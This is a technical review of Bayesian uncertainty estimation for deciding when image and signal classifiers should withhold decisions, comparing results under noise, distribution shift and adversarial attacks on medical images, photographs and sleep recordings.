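Ahmed and colleagues tested the whole proposal on medical images in 2022, using predictive variance to decide which cases to withhold. They concluded that withholding cases improves accuracy on the rest, and that a growing number of withheld cases or an abrupt rise in variance indicates that the model is failing. Their tables show that the gain in accuracy is large under noise but nearly disappears under some attacks, and that the number of withheld cases is a poor indicator of how badly the model is doing.

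### The networks and the images

Ahmed and colleagues trained an ordinary and a Bayesian version of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The Bayesian version used variational density propagation. They used three datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. PathMNIST has nine types of tissue from colorectal cancer slides, DermaMNIST has seven kinds of skin lesion, and OrganAMNIST has eleven organs cropped from CT scans. The researchers trained both networks only on clean images.

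The researchers then added Gaussian noise, an independent random change to every pixel, to the test images:

| | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | OrganAMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 7,180 | 2,005 | 17,778 |
| Ordinary network, clean images | 83% correct | 74% | 90% |
| Ordinary network, heaviest noise | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Bayesian network, clean images | 84% | 73% | 90% |
| Bayesian network, heaviest noise | 27% | 62% | 23% |

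The ordinary network's confidence did not reflect this collapse in accuracy. On DermaMNIST, its average softmax value was about 91% with almost no noise and about 99% with the heaviest noise, when only 11% of its answers were right.

The Bayesian network's greater accuracy under noise is a separate benefit from its warnings. Other Bayesian networks don't always have this greater accuracy, as Izmailov and colleagues found on noisy digits.

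Ahmed and colleagues also ran the three standard attacks on 400 randomly chosen images per test. They used PGD and Carlini-Wagner at one setting each and FGSM at four strengths, where strength is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

### How they set the threshold

They set the strictest of three fixed thresholds at the median variance of the correct answers at the lowest noise level. Half of those answers have a higher variance, so this threshold must withhold about half of the network's correct answers even on clean images. The share it withheld on clean images was 43% on PathMNIST, 50% on DermaMNIST and 40% on OrganAMNIST. They chose the two looser thresholds by hand, from plots of variance against noise.

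Their alternative was a second network that predicted a separate threshold for each image. They trained it on clean and noisy versions of the training images to output the variance that the Bayesian classifier had given to the clean version. In effect, it estimated how uncertain the classifier would be about an image without the noise, and the system withheld the decision if the actual variance was higher.

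A clean image that is hard to classify should therefore get a high threshold, making the system less likely to withhold it. This may be why the learned thresholds let more errors through on clean PathMNIST images. With one version of them, the system withheld 20% of the images and misclassified 8% of the rest, compared with 36% withheld and 4% of the rest misclassified under the loosest fixed threshold.

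On OrganAMNIST, the second network had almost no advantage over fixed thresholds under noise. At every noise level, each of its two versions was within two percentage points of one of the fixed thresholds in both the share of cases withheld and the accuracy on the rest.

### Results under noise

The table below shows the results on PathMNIST with the strictest threshold. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of all images that leave the system with a wrong label.

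| Noise | Accuracy without a threshold | Cases withheld | Accuracy on decided cases | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 50.3% | 96.8% | 1.6% |
| Low | 79.8% | 62.0% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Medium | 65.4% | 74.2% | 97.4% | 0.7% |
| High | 35.0% | 86.4% | 93.2% | 0.9% |

The threshold worked as proposed. Under high noise, the network without the threshold would have mislabelled about 4,660 of the 7,180 images. With it, the network labelled 975 of the images and got about 66 of those wrong. The share of wrong answers let through never rose above its level on clean images.

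The variance also behaved as intended. The median variance for all PathMNIST images varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the noise levels, but the median for wrong answers varied by a factor of only 2.7. Much of the overall rise therefore seems to come from the network making more mistakes, since its mistakes already had high variance.

The system creates a lot of manual work. At the strictest threshold, it sends 503 of every 1,000 clean PathMNIST images to a person, including about 361 that the network had already classified correctly. Averaged over all thresholds and noise levels, the system withheld just over half the cases on each dataset. Accuracy rose by an average of 24 percentage points on PathMNIST and 16 on each of the other two.

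Sending more images to a person didn't always make the network more accurate on the rest. On DermaMNIST under high noise, the loosest threshold sent 59% of the images to a person, and the network classified 78.1% of the rest correctly. The strictest threshold sent 79%, and accuracy on the rest was 77.7%. The network's error rate on the additional 20% of images was about the same as on the images it kept.

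On OrganAMNIST, the results depended heavily on the threshold. Under high noise, the network decided 10% of the images at the strictest setting, with 80% accuracy, and 41% at the loosest, with 61% accuracy. At the loosest setting, one image in six got a wrong label that nobody would have reviewed.

### Results under attack

The same PathMNIST threshold gave much less consistent results on attacked images:

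| Attack | Accuracy without a threshold | Cases withheld | Accuracy on decided cases | Wrong answers let through | Median variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.001 | 81.0% | 49.3% | 96.6% | 1.8% | 0.008 |
| FGSM, 0.005 | 48.8% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 10.3% | 0.162 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 21.0% | 56.8% | 31.2% | 29.8% | 0.028 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 13.8% | 56.8% | 22.5% | 33.5% | 0.052 |
| PGD, 0.005 | 45.3% | 75.5% | 67.3% | 8.0% | 0.129 |
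| Carlini-Wagner | 43.8% | 62.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 1.139 |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Bayesian classifier misclassified 225 of the 400 images. The threshold led the system to withhold 223 of those wrong answers and only 26 of the 175 correct ones. The ordinary network had classified only one image correctly.

The attack's design probably explains part of this success. Carlini-Wagner changes an image as little as possible, and Ahmed and colleagues ran it without requiring any extra margin. The altered image therefore tends to lie just across the boundary between two classes, where the softmax hides the least uncertainty.

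FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, so it can move an image well past the decision boundary. At a strength of 0.01, it cut accuracy to 21%, but the system withheld a decision on only 57% of the images. It labeled fewer than a third of the rest correctly, so about 30% of all the images got a wrong label with no warning.

The variance fell as this attack grew stronger. Between strengths of 0.005 and 0.01, the median dropped from 0.162 to 0.028 while accuracy more than halved. For wrong answers alone, the median fell from 1.58 at a strength of 0.001 to 0.29 at 0.005 and 0.06 at 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the irregular pattern to how FGSM optimises its changes. The softmax may also have hidden some of the uncertainty, but they didn't test for this.

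They also report that the ranking reversed under a stronger PGD attack on PathMNIST, with a limit of 0.008. Wrong answers had a median variance of 0.44 and correct answers 0.65, so a threshold on variance would tend to withhold the correct answers first.

The second network was trained without attacked images, and on PathMNIST its thresholds helped little against the stronger attacks. Under PGD, its two versions withheld around 40% of the images, and accuracy on the rest was 43.9% and 42.7%, compared with 45.3% for all the images. Withholding the same number at random would have worked about as well. The thresholds worked better on OrganAMNIST, where one version raised accuracy under PGD from 63% to 86% by withholding 71% of the images.

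### Whether a longer queue means a worse model

For the number of withheld cases to reveal a failing model, it should rise most when accuracy falls most. On PathMNIST, low noise reduced the network's accuracy by about four percentage points and raised the share of withheld cases from 50% to 62%. FGSM at 0.01 reduced accuracy by 63 points but raised that share to only 57%. An operator monitoring only the number of withheld cases would therefore have thought the noise was the more serious problem.

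On OrganAMNIST, the strictest threshold withheld 46% of clean images but only 39% of images under the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though accuracy fell from 90% to 69%. With 400 images, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

The threshold nevertheless withheld 122 of the 123 wrong answers in this test. The share of withheld answers that were wrong rose from about 21% on clean images to about 78% under attack. Reviewers would have noticed this change once they had labelled the withheld cases, but someone who only counted the cases would have seen an apparent improvement.

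Ahmed and colleagues write that the variance was higher under every attack than on clean images, but that claim is hard to reconcile with these results. Their strictest OrganAMNIST threshold, 0.00000002, came from correct answers on almost clean images. The median variance for all images under the Carlini-Wagner attack was about a fifth of that threshold.

### What the design leaves open

The most important missing comparison is with a threshold on softmax confidence. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two networks' accuracy and showed that the ordinary network's average confidence stays high under noise, but they didn't test how many errors a threshold on either network's softmax confidence would have caught.

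The comparison matters because their variance depends heavily on the softmax value. In the two-class tangent formula, the factor $\big(p(1-p)\big)^2$ is about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.00000001 when $p$ is 0.9999. Unless the raw scores' variance is about 10,000 times larger in the second case, the predictive variance ranks the two cases in the same order as plain softmax confidence. The Bayesian network's softmax values might therefore have caught many of the same errors without any variance calculation.

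This steep dependence may also explain why the thresholds differ so much between datasets. The strictest threshold is 0.08 for DermaMNIST and 0.00000002 for OrganAMNIST, a factor of four million, even though the network design and method are the same. A variance of 0.001 would pass every fixed threshold on DermaMNIST, two of the three on PathMNIST, and only the loosest on OrganAMNIST. A threshold has no meaning apart from its task, so developers can't reuse it on another.

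The researchers chose the fixed thresholds using labelled test images with added Gaussian noise, then reported results on images from the same test sets with the same kind of noise. Each threshold is a single number fitted to thousands of images, so it can't overfit much. The larger problem is that developers don't know in advance how their images will degrade. The threshold tests also included no other natural changes, such as a new hospital or scanner, or classes absent from training.

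The attacks targeted only the label and did not try to keep the variance low, so any low variance on a wrong answer was a side effect. According to *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attacker can target a Bayesian model's entire predictive distribution. An attacker who wanted wrong answers with low variance could therefore presumably produce them more often.

The PGD attack may also have been too weak. Each of its 50 steps could change a pixel by 2/255, or about 0.008, which is more than the total change of 0.005 allowed on PathMNIST, so the steps could overshoot the limit instead of searching within it. With the limit raised to 0.008, PGD still left the Bayesian network with 43% accuracy, while a single FGSM step of 0.01 left it with 21%. Fifty steps would normally do more damage than one, so the network's apparent resistance to PGD is doubtful.

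### Comparisons with other Bayesian methods

The same research group compared density propagation with other Bayesian methods on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Carannante, Dera and colleagues, in *Self-Assessment and Robust Anomaly Detection with Bayesian Deep Learning*, set one threshold at the average variance of correct answers on clean test images. They set another at the point where noise had raised the average variance by a statistically significant amount. They then pooled images with 15 kinds of corruption and counted how many wrong and correct answers each method flagged:

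| Method | MNIST: errors flagged | MNIST: correct answers flagged | CIFAR-10: errors flagged | CIFAR-10: correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density propagation with tangents | 82% | 25% | 90% | 31% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 40% | 34% | 51% | 46% |
| Variational inference with sampling | 35% | 26% | not tested | not tested |

Density propagation flagged far more of the errors and fewer of the correct answers than dropout did, so a different threshold couldn't have made dropout match it. Dropout did little better than flagging images at random, which is surprising given how well it chose retinal images for referral in the study by Leibig and colleagues. Its poor result here may reflect the particular networks and their training more than dropout in general. The comparison left out deep ensembles and softmax confidence.

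On unfamiliar images, the advantage was less clear. The average variance on pictures of clothing was about 30 times the clean-digit threshold for density propagation and 29 times for dropout. With CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, the ratios were about 7 and 2.

Carannante and Bouaynaya (2023) returned to medical images in *Bayesian Deep Learning Detection of Anomalies and Failure*, comparing several Bayesian methods on noisy, attacked and unfamiliar data. In the Rowan University doctoral thesis *From Point Estimates to Predictive Distributions in Machine Learning Models*, Carannante (2023) replaced the Gaussian with a set of weighted samples called particles, which can represent distributions of any shape. Carannante calls the resulting variance "a reliable metric" of the model's confidence under various shifts.

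*BaSIS-Net* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2024) developed the particle method further and proposed a test for any useful uncertainty: it should rise steadily as noise or an attack gets stronger. The 2022 PathMNIST results fail this test under FGSM. The particle method passed it on digits and CIFAR-10, while dropout, sampled variational inference and a deep ensemble did not. The plots for this test leave out density propagation, so they don't show whether particles fixed the problem seen in 2022.

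The particle method's variance also reflects only the uncertainty in the last layer's weights. When the method classifies an image, it averages the particles' outputs at each layer and passes only that average to the next, which discards the uncertainty from the earlier layers.

The 2024 experiments weaken the earlier claim that density propagation makes a network inherently robust. Under medium noise on CIFAR-10, density propagation was 61% accurate, compared with 60% for an ordinary network, 70% for dropout and 72% for the particle method. Under a weak FGSM attack on digits, it was 73% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. Its single pass on a CIFAR-10 image also took about 34 times as long as the ordinary network's, which was longer than the 20 runs used for dropout.

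The group's most recent comparison covers segmentation models, which label every pixel of a scan instead of giving the whole image one label. In *Testing the Trust*, Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary and Bayesian models behaved similarly on clean or mildly corrupted images and diverged as the corruption got worse. Under severe corruption, models that learned and propagated uncertainty during training tended to be more accurate, and their uncertainty tended to follow their errors more closely.

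## Evidence from image corruption and changes of data source

Other researchers have tested Bayesian classifiers on many more kinds of shift than Ahmed and colleagues did and compared them with deep ensembles and softmax confidence.

### Calibration as corruption gets stronger

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertising records, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For the photographs, they applied 16 kinds of corruption to each test set, at five strengths each.

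They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of both, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides an ordinary network's raw scores by a constant chosen to make the network well calibrated on unshifted data.

To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives this calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the 80 corrupted copies had an error below the first figure, half below the second, and three quarters below the third.

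| Method | CIFAR-10: 25%, 50%, 75% of copies | ImageNet: 25%, 50%, 75% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7, 12.7, 28.8 | 5.7, 10.2, 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2, 4.9, 18.0 | 3.1, 7.2, 12.9 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9, 13.6, 29.2 | 3.4, 7.1, 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 2.9, 6.4, 18.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1, 3.4, 17.4 | 1.7, 4.3, 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1, 3.7, 11.0 | 2.2, 3.2, 5.3 |

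Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling did about as well as the ensemble under weak corruption but much worse under strong corruption, because a constant that suits clean images doesn't suit badly corrupted ones. On the advertising records, where the researchers replaced some of the entries with random ones, temperature scaling made the network's probabilities worse.

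An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its size might explain its success. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The larger networks were no better under medium or strong corruption.

Disagreement between the members is a more likely explanation. Suppose each of five networks gives a probability of 0.95 to the class it prefers. The average for "cat" is 0.95 if all five choose "cat" for a clear photograph, but only 0.59 if two of them choose "dog" for a blurred one. Temperature scaling can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the same probabilities to any two images with the same raw scores. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

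The ensemble didn't perform best on every test. Variational inference did best on shifted MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to train on larger tasks. They also warn that rankings on MNIST don't carry over to other data. Much of the evidence for density propagation comes from MNIST. On the advertising records, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once more than 60% of the category entries were random.

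Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

Good calibration is also not enough for a review queue. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each of them 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so it can't be used to pick out the doubtful images. Later studies therefore directly measure how well uncertainty ranks the cases.

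### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues studied rodent sleep using real changes of data source instead of artificial corruption. Their classifiers label each four-second stretch of an electrical recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the classifiers on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested them on 36 more from the same collection.

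They then tested the classifiers on 50 recordings from five shifted groups. Twenty-eight came from mice with narcolepsy and 22 from other laboratories, including eight of rats. The groups could also differ in equipment, the signals recorded, and how people had labelled the sleep stages.

The researchers used two network designs. U-Sleep was originally made for human sleep, and CNN-GRU combines convolutional filters with a component that carries information along the recording. With each design, they tried nine approximations:

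- last-layer Laplace
- variational inference, and a variant with one fixed variance for all weights
- stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics
- SWAG, and SWA, which keeps only the average weights from the same procedure
- deep ensembles of ten networks
- MultiSWAG and MultiSWA, which combine ten SWAG or SWA solutions

Averaging over networks helped much more on the shifted groups than on familiar mice. Sørensen and colleagues measured accuracy with macro F1, which balances missed stages against false ones and weights the three stages equally. For U-Sleep, the best method raised macro F1 from 89.7 to 91.9 on familiar mice and from 76.0 to 82.5 on the shifted groups. CNN-GRU improved less than U-Sleep on the shifted groups, from 77.1 to 79.7.

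They then used predictive entropy for four tasks. The first three columns show AUROC (higher is better), and the last shows AURC (lower is better).

| Classifier | Shifted recordings | Artifacts | Disagreement between human scorers | Errors on shifted data (AURC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| U-Sleep, last-layer Laplace | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
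| U-Sleep, Langevin dynamics | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.041 |
| U-Sleep, SWAG | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.041 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.027 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.026 |
| CNN-GRU, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.036 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWA | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.055 |
| Somnotate | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.072 |
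| Spindle | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.043 |

The U-Sleep results in the last column support the proposal best here. With MultiSWAG, the error rate among the stretches the classifier decided itself, averaged over all possible thresholds, fell from 5.4% to 2.6%. Some of that improvement comes from making fewer mistakes overall, because this average (the AURC) reflects both accuracy and ranking. A plain deep ensemble did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from combining separately trained networks. SWAG achieved about half the gain with one training run instead of ten.

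The figures for shifted recordings are less useful for a review queue than they look. The researchers averaged the entropy over each day-long recording of 21,600 four-second stretches. Averaging can reveal a rise in uncertainty too small to see in any single stretch, but a review queue requires a decision about each stretch.

The ordinary U-Sleep network's uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting artifacts, which are stretches of faulty signal. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so the network tended to be more certain about artifacts than about clean signal. Langevin dynamics raised the AUROC to 0.66 but was worse than MultiSWAG at finding shifted recordings and errors. No approximation was clearly better than the ordinary network at finding stretches of the recording that two human scorers labelled differently. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that such disagreement reflects ambiguity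 in the recording or in the labelling rules.

The last-layer Laplace approximation changed nothing in any column. Ovadia and colleagues had also found that methods limited to the last layer helped little on shifted data and sometimes did worse than an ordinary network.

The classifiers that were best at detecting shifted recordings were not the best at detecting errors. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWA raised the score for detecting shifted recordings from 0.75 to 0.85 but left the AURC at 0.055. Somnotate and Spindle, two established sleep-scoring programs that use no Bayesian averaging, detected shifted recordings better than any of the Bayesian versions. But Somnotate had a worse AURC than even the ordinary networks, so an operator using it would often know that a recording was unfamiliar but not which of its thousands of labels to check.

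### Shifts that hardly show

A single photograph gives a monitor much less information than a day of recordings. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) measured how well uncertainty separates clean CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted ones, using 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They compared softmax with single networks trained to output a range of plausible probabilities for each class, including their own version, DAPPr.

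Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when the most confident answers are mostly on clean photographs. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the percentage of clean photographs in the mix. That is 50 if each corrupted copy of the test set is compared with the original, since the two have the same number of photographs.

| Severity of corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
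|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

At the mildest level, none of the seven methods scored above about 59, which is only a little better than guessing. Even at the strongest level, the two groups overlapped considerably.

This test included no Bayesian network or ensemble, but others in the same work did. Ni and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and mixed its test images with photographs of places. The ordinary network scored 51.7, dropout 44.5 and an ensemble of ten networks 57.1. Their accuracies were 58%, 52% and 64%, respectively.

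A mild shift may be harmless even if uncertainty doesn't reveal it, because the classifier may still classify the photograph correctly. A shift is dangerous when it is hard to detect and also causes errors. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found such a shift in hospital records. They trained models to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital, using measurements from the first 48 hours. They left one group of patients out of training at a time, then checked whether the model's uncertainty was higher for that group than for patients like those in the training data.

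None of the models, which included ordinary networks, dropout, variational inference and several kinds of ensemble, could reliably identify any of the groups except newborns. For emergency admissions, uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying these patients. Predictions were also much worse for them, with an AUROC for predicting death between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. A hospital that began to admit emergency patients would have received poor predictions without any warning, and might have noticed only after treating several of them.

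Ulmer and colleagues moved models between two collections of records, one from a Boston hospital and the other from many American hospitals. The collections hardly overlapped in a plot, yet the models predicted deaths about as well on the new collection as on their own. Two Bayesian methods detected the change when moved from the Boston records to the larger collection, but not in the other direction. A warning would have correctly signalled that the data had changed, but it would have wrongly suggested that the predictions had become less reliable.

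Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one measurement at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 to imitate data-entry errors. Most models became more certain as the values became more extreme. This fits the theory that a ReLU network's confidence generally approaches 1 far from the data. They explain that averaging several networks widens the uncertain strips along the borders between classes, but the averaged prediction remains confident in most of the space far from the data.

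Variational inference and one type of ensemble did become more uncertain as the values grew. The ensemble pulled each member toward a different random starting point, which kept the members diverse. Variational inference probably succeeded because it had learned the task poorly. Its AUROC for predicting death was only about 0.63, so its sampled networks may have disagreed because none of them fitted the data well.

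### Detecting unusual inputs is not detecting errors

The emergency patients and the move between hospital collections illustrate the distinction Jaeger and colleagues draw between outliers and failures. They also found that the research had split into separate fields, each with its own tests and competing methods, so methods with the same purpose had never been compared across fields. Most tests of failure detection used only data like the training data, and tests of outlier detection used only classes absent from training, so the many realistic shifts in between were largely untested.

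Jaeger and colleagues ran all the methods through the same tests and scored them by AURC. The tests included corrupted photographs, images from new hospitals, unseen breeds or subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. The team used a small convolutional network (CNN) and a larger vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. A ViT processes an image as a sequence of patches. The only Bayesian method was Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 runs per image.

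The table gives some of the results. Lower values are better. "Softmax" is the ordinary network's confidence, and "dropout softmax" is the confidence after averaging the 50 runs. "Dropout disagreement" is the mutual information between the runs.

| Shift | CNN: softmax | CNN: dropout softmax | CNN: dropout disagreement | ViT: softmax | ViT: dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
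| CIFAR-100, unseen subtypes | 0.230 | 0.217 | 0.221 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.145 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.063 | 0.304 |

Softmax, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on every test except those with new classes. Dropout helped the CNN on three of these four shifts but made the ViT worse on all four. On lymph node slides from a new hospital, dropout raised the ViT's AURC to almost five times that of plain softmax. Dropout did slightly better than plain softmax on slides from the original hospitals, so a developer who tested only on those slides would not have expected this.

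On all four shifts, disagreement between the CNN's dropout runs was a worse guide to errors than the confidence of their averaged prediction. The same pattern appeared on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and on unseen subtypes of ImageNet classes. The Bayesian proposal, however, relies on disagreement between plausible networks. Sørensen and colleagues also got their improvements with the entropy of the averaged prediction rather than a measure of disagreement. In both studies, Bayesian averaging helped mainly by improving the prediction, which made its ordinary confidence more informative.

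The choice of network mattered more than the choice of uncertainty score. Replacing the CNN with the ViT cut the AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 to about a tenth of its value. The ViT made far fewer errors than the CNN but was no better at ranking them.

Whether ConfidNet, another method in the comparison, beats dropout depends on the measure. ConfidNet adds a component that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced its inventors' finding that it ranked errors better than dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it did better than ConfidNet by AURC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

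In earlier comparisons, rounding may have made softmax look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, the standard 32-bit number format can round the softmax value to exactly 1, so confident and extremely confident answers get the same score. This affected 82% of the ViT's answers on unshifted CIFAR-10. Using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers from 86% to 95%, a larger improvement than most new methods offer. Developers can get much of this improvement by dividing the raw scores by a constant before the softmax.

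These results don't rule out a benefit from Bayesian averaging, because Jaeger and colleagues didn't test deep ensembles, which did best in Ovadia and colleagues' study. In the sleep study, an ordinary network's softmax entropy had about twice the AURC of an ensemble on U-Sleep, and about one and a half times on CNN-GRU. Dropout is the easiest of the common Bayesian methods for a developer to add, but it has a weaker record than ensembles. It helps with some networks and datasets and hurts with others.

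### Reading the network's internal features

A network's softmax output omits most of what the network computed about an image. One type of ViT, for example, represents each image with 768 internal features, and the softmax confidence reduces them to one number. So two images can get the same confidence even if one has typical features for its class and the other has very unusual ones. Many methods therefore measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

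These methods are good at detecting new classes but often poor at detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the centre of a class relative to how much they normally vary. With the ViT, it had a lower (better) AURC than softmax when the new images showed digits left out of training (0.124 against 0.147). Its AURC was higher than softmax's on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.016 against 0.010) and more than twice softmax's on wildlife photographs from new locations.

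Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, confirmed this with newer methods. They compared softmax with 18 alternatives on corrupted ImageNet photographs, on drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes, and on natural photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. In their detailed results for three networks, only one alternative ranked errors better than softmax on average for any network, and it already combined softmax with a feature measure. On a ViT, an improved Mahalanobis method from 2025 detected errors with an AUROC of 0.46, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for softmax.

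They explain that most feature distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax already measures. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, improved a distance's AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

The paper's own method, CANARY, first removes from an image's features the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from the remaining features to the hundredth-nearest training image of the predicted class. Finally, it converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles and combines them, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

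Across five networks and 77 shifted datasets, CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons, and the differences in the other three were negligible. But the gains were small. On the network whose softmax was weakest, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.832 to 0.841, and on a ViT with better softmax confidence it rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545. The method adds about 50 microseconds per image and needs no further training, so it takes much less compute than an ensemble. Shin and Kim didn't compare it with an ensemble or any other Bayesian method.

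CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class. An ensemble might detect such an error if its members learned different features, but if they all learned the same misleading features, they would agree on the wrong answer.

Some papers claim much larger gains from internal features. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a second network to predict errors from patterns in the first network's layers. The second network's AUROC averaged 79% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for softmax. But that average comes from three training runs that scored 91%, 50% and 96%, and the 50% run predicted errors no better than chance.

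Arunan's softmax score is also doubtful because it is at chance level, which suggests a fault in the comparison. Jaeger and colleagues measured about 94% for softmax on the same dataset, with a classifier of about the same accuracy. The best of Arunan's three runs was only slightly above that figure, which needed no extra network.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model works as a classifier when it chooses from a fixed list of answers. Ni and colleagues adapted Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023, to a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested whether its uncertainty separated those questions from three other sets. The ordinary model's AUROC was between 53% and 64%. Dropout changed these figures by no more than 0.01 points and an ensemble by less than one point. The ensemble did reduce the calibration error from 11.3 to 8.9 percentage points.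 Its members all started from the same pretrained model, so they may have disagreed too little, as de Jong and colleagues found with image classifiers. DAPPr, which trains the model differently, separated the question sets with an AUROC between 90% and 95% using a single model. These AUROCs measure how well uncertainty identifies where a question came from, not whether the model answered it correctly, and a model trained on one set of science questions may well answer another set correctly.

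## Inputs altered to deceive the classifier

An attacker looks for the change to an image that does the most harm, whereas blur, noise and new hospitals change images without regard to the classifier. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, predictive variance caught nearly every error under one attack but missed many under another. Other experiments explain much of that inconsistency and show that an attacker can manipulate the classifier's uncertainty as well as its label.

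### Why an altered input might stand out

Most arrangements of pixels look like static. Natural images occupy only a thin region, which researchers call the data manifold. Moving along the manifold changes what the picture shows, as when a 3 turns into an 8. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues argue that an adversarial change must push the image off the manifold, because it leaves the content as it was. The training data barely constrain a network's predictions there, so networks that are plausible given those data should disagree.

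To test this, they measured the variance across 50 dropout runs on each altered image and compared it with the variance on the original. One of their attacks takes many small steps, much like PGD. They ran one version that stopped as soon as the network made a mistake and another that continued well past that point. The table shows how often the uncertainty rose.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average size of the change, CIFAR-10 |
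|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 92% | 75% | 2.74 |
| Many steps, stopping at the first mistake | 99% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Many steps, continuing past it | 61% | 4% | 2.14 |
| Saliency map attack, which changes selected pixels | 99% | 94% | 3.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 93% | 2.70 |

Every attack except the version that continued past the first mistake usually raised the uncertainty, and usually by more than random noise of the same size did.

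Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, studied four Bayesian methods on MNIST. One, similar to density propagation, passes means and variances through the layers. All four methods lost accuracy under attack, but their uncertainty rose, much as it did under Gaussian noise. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could be used to detect attacks, though they tried only FGSM.

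Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, extended the idea to a larger network that classifies cats and dogs. They argued for mutual information over predictive entropy, because an ambiguous digit has high entropy even if nobody has tampered with it. They also showed that predictive variance, summed over the classes, is the first term of a series for the mutual information. In the earlier example, where three networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, that term makes up about three quarters of the mutual information. Arguments about mutual information therefore largely apply to variance too.

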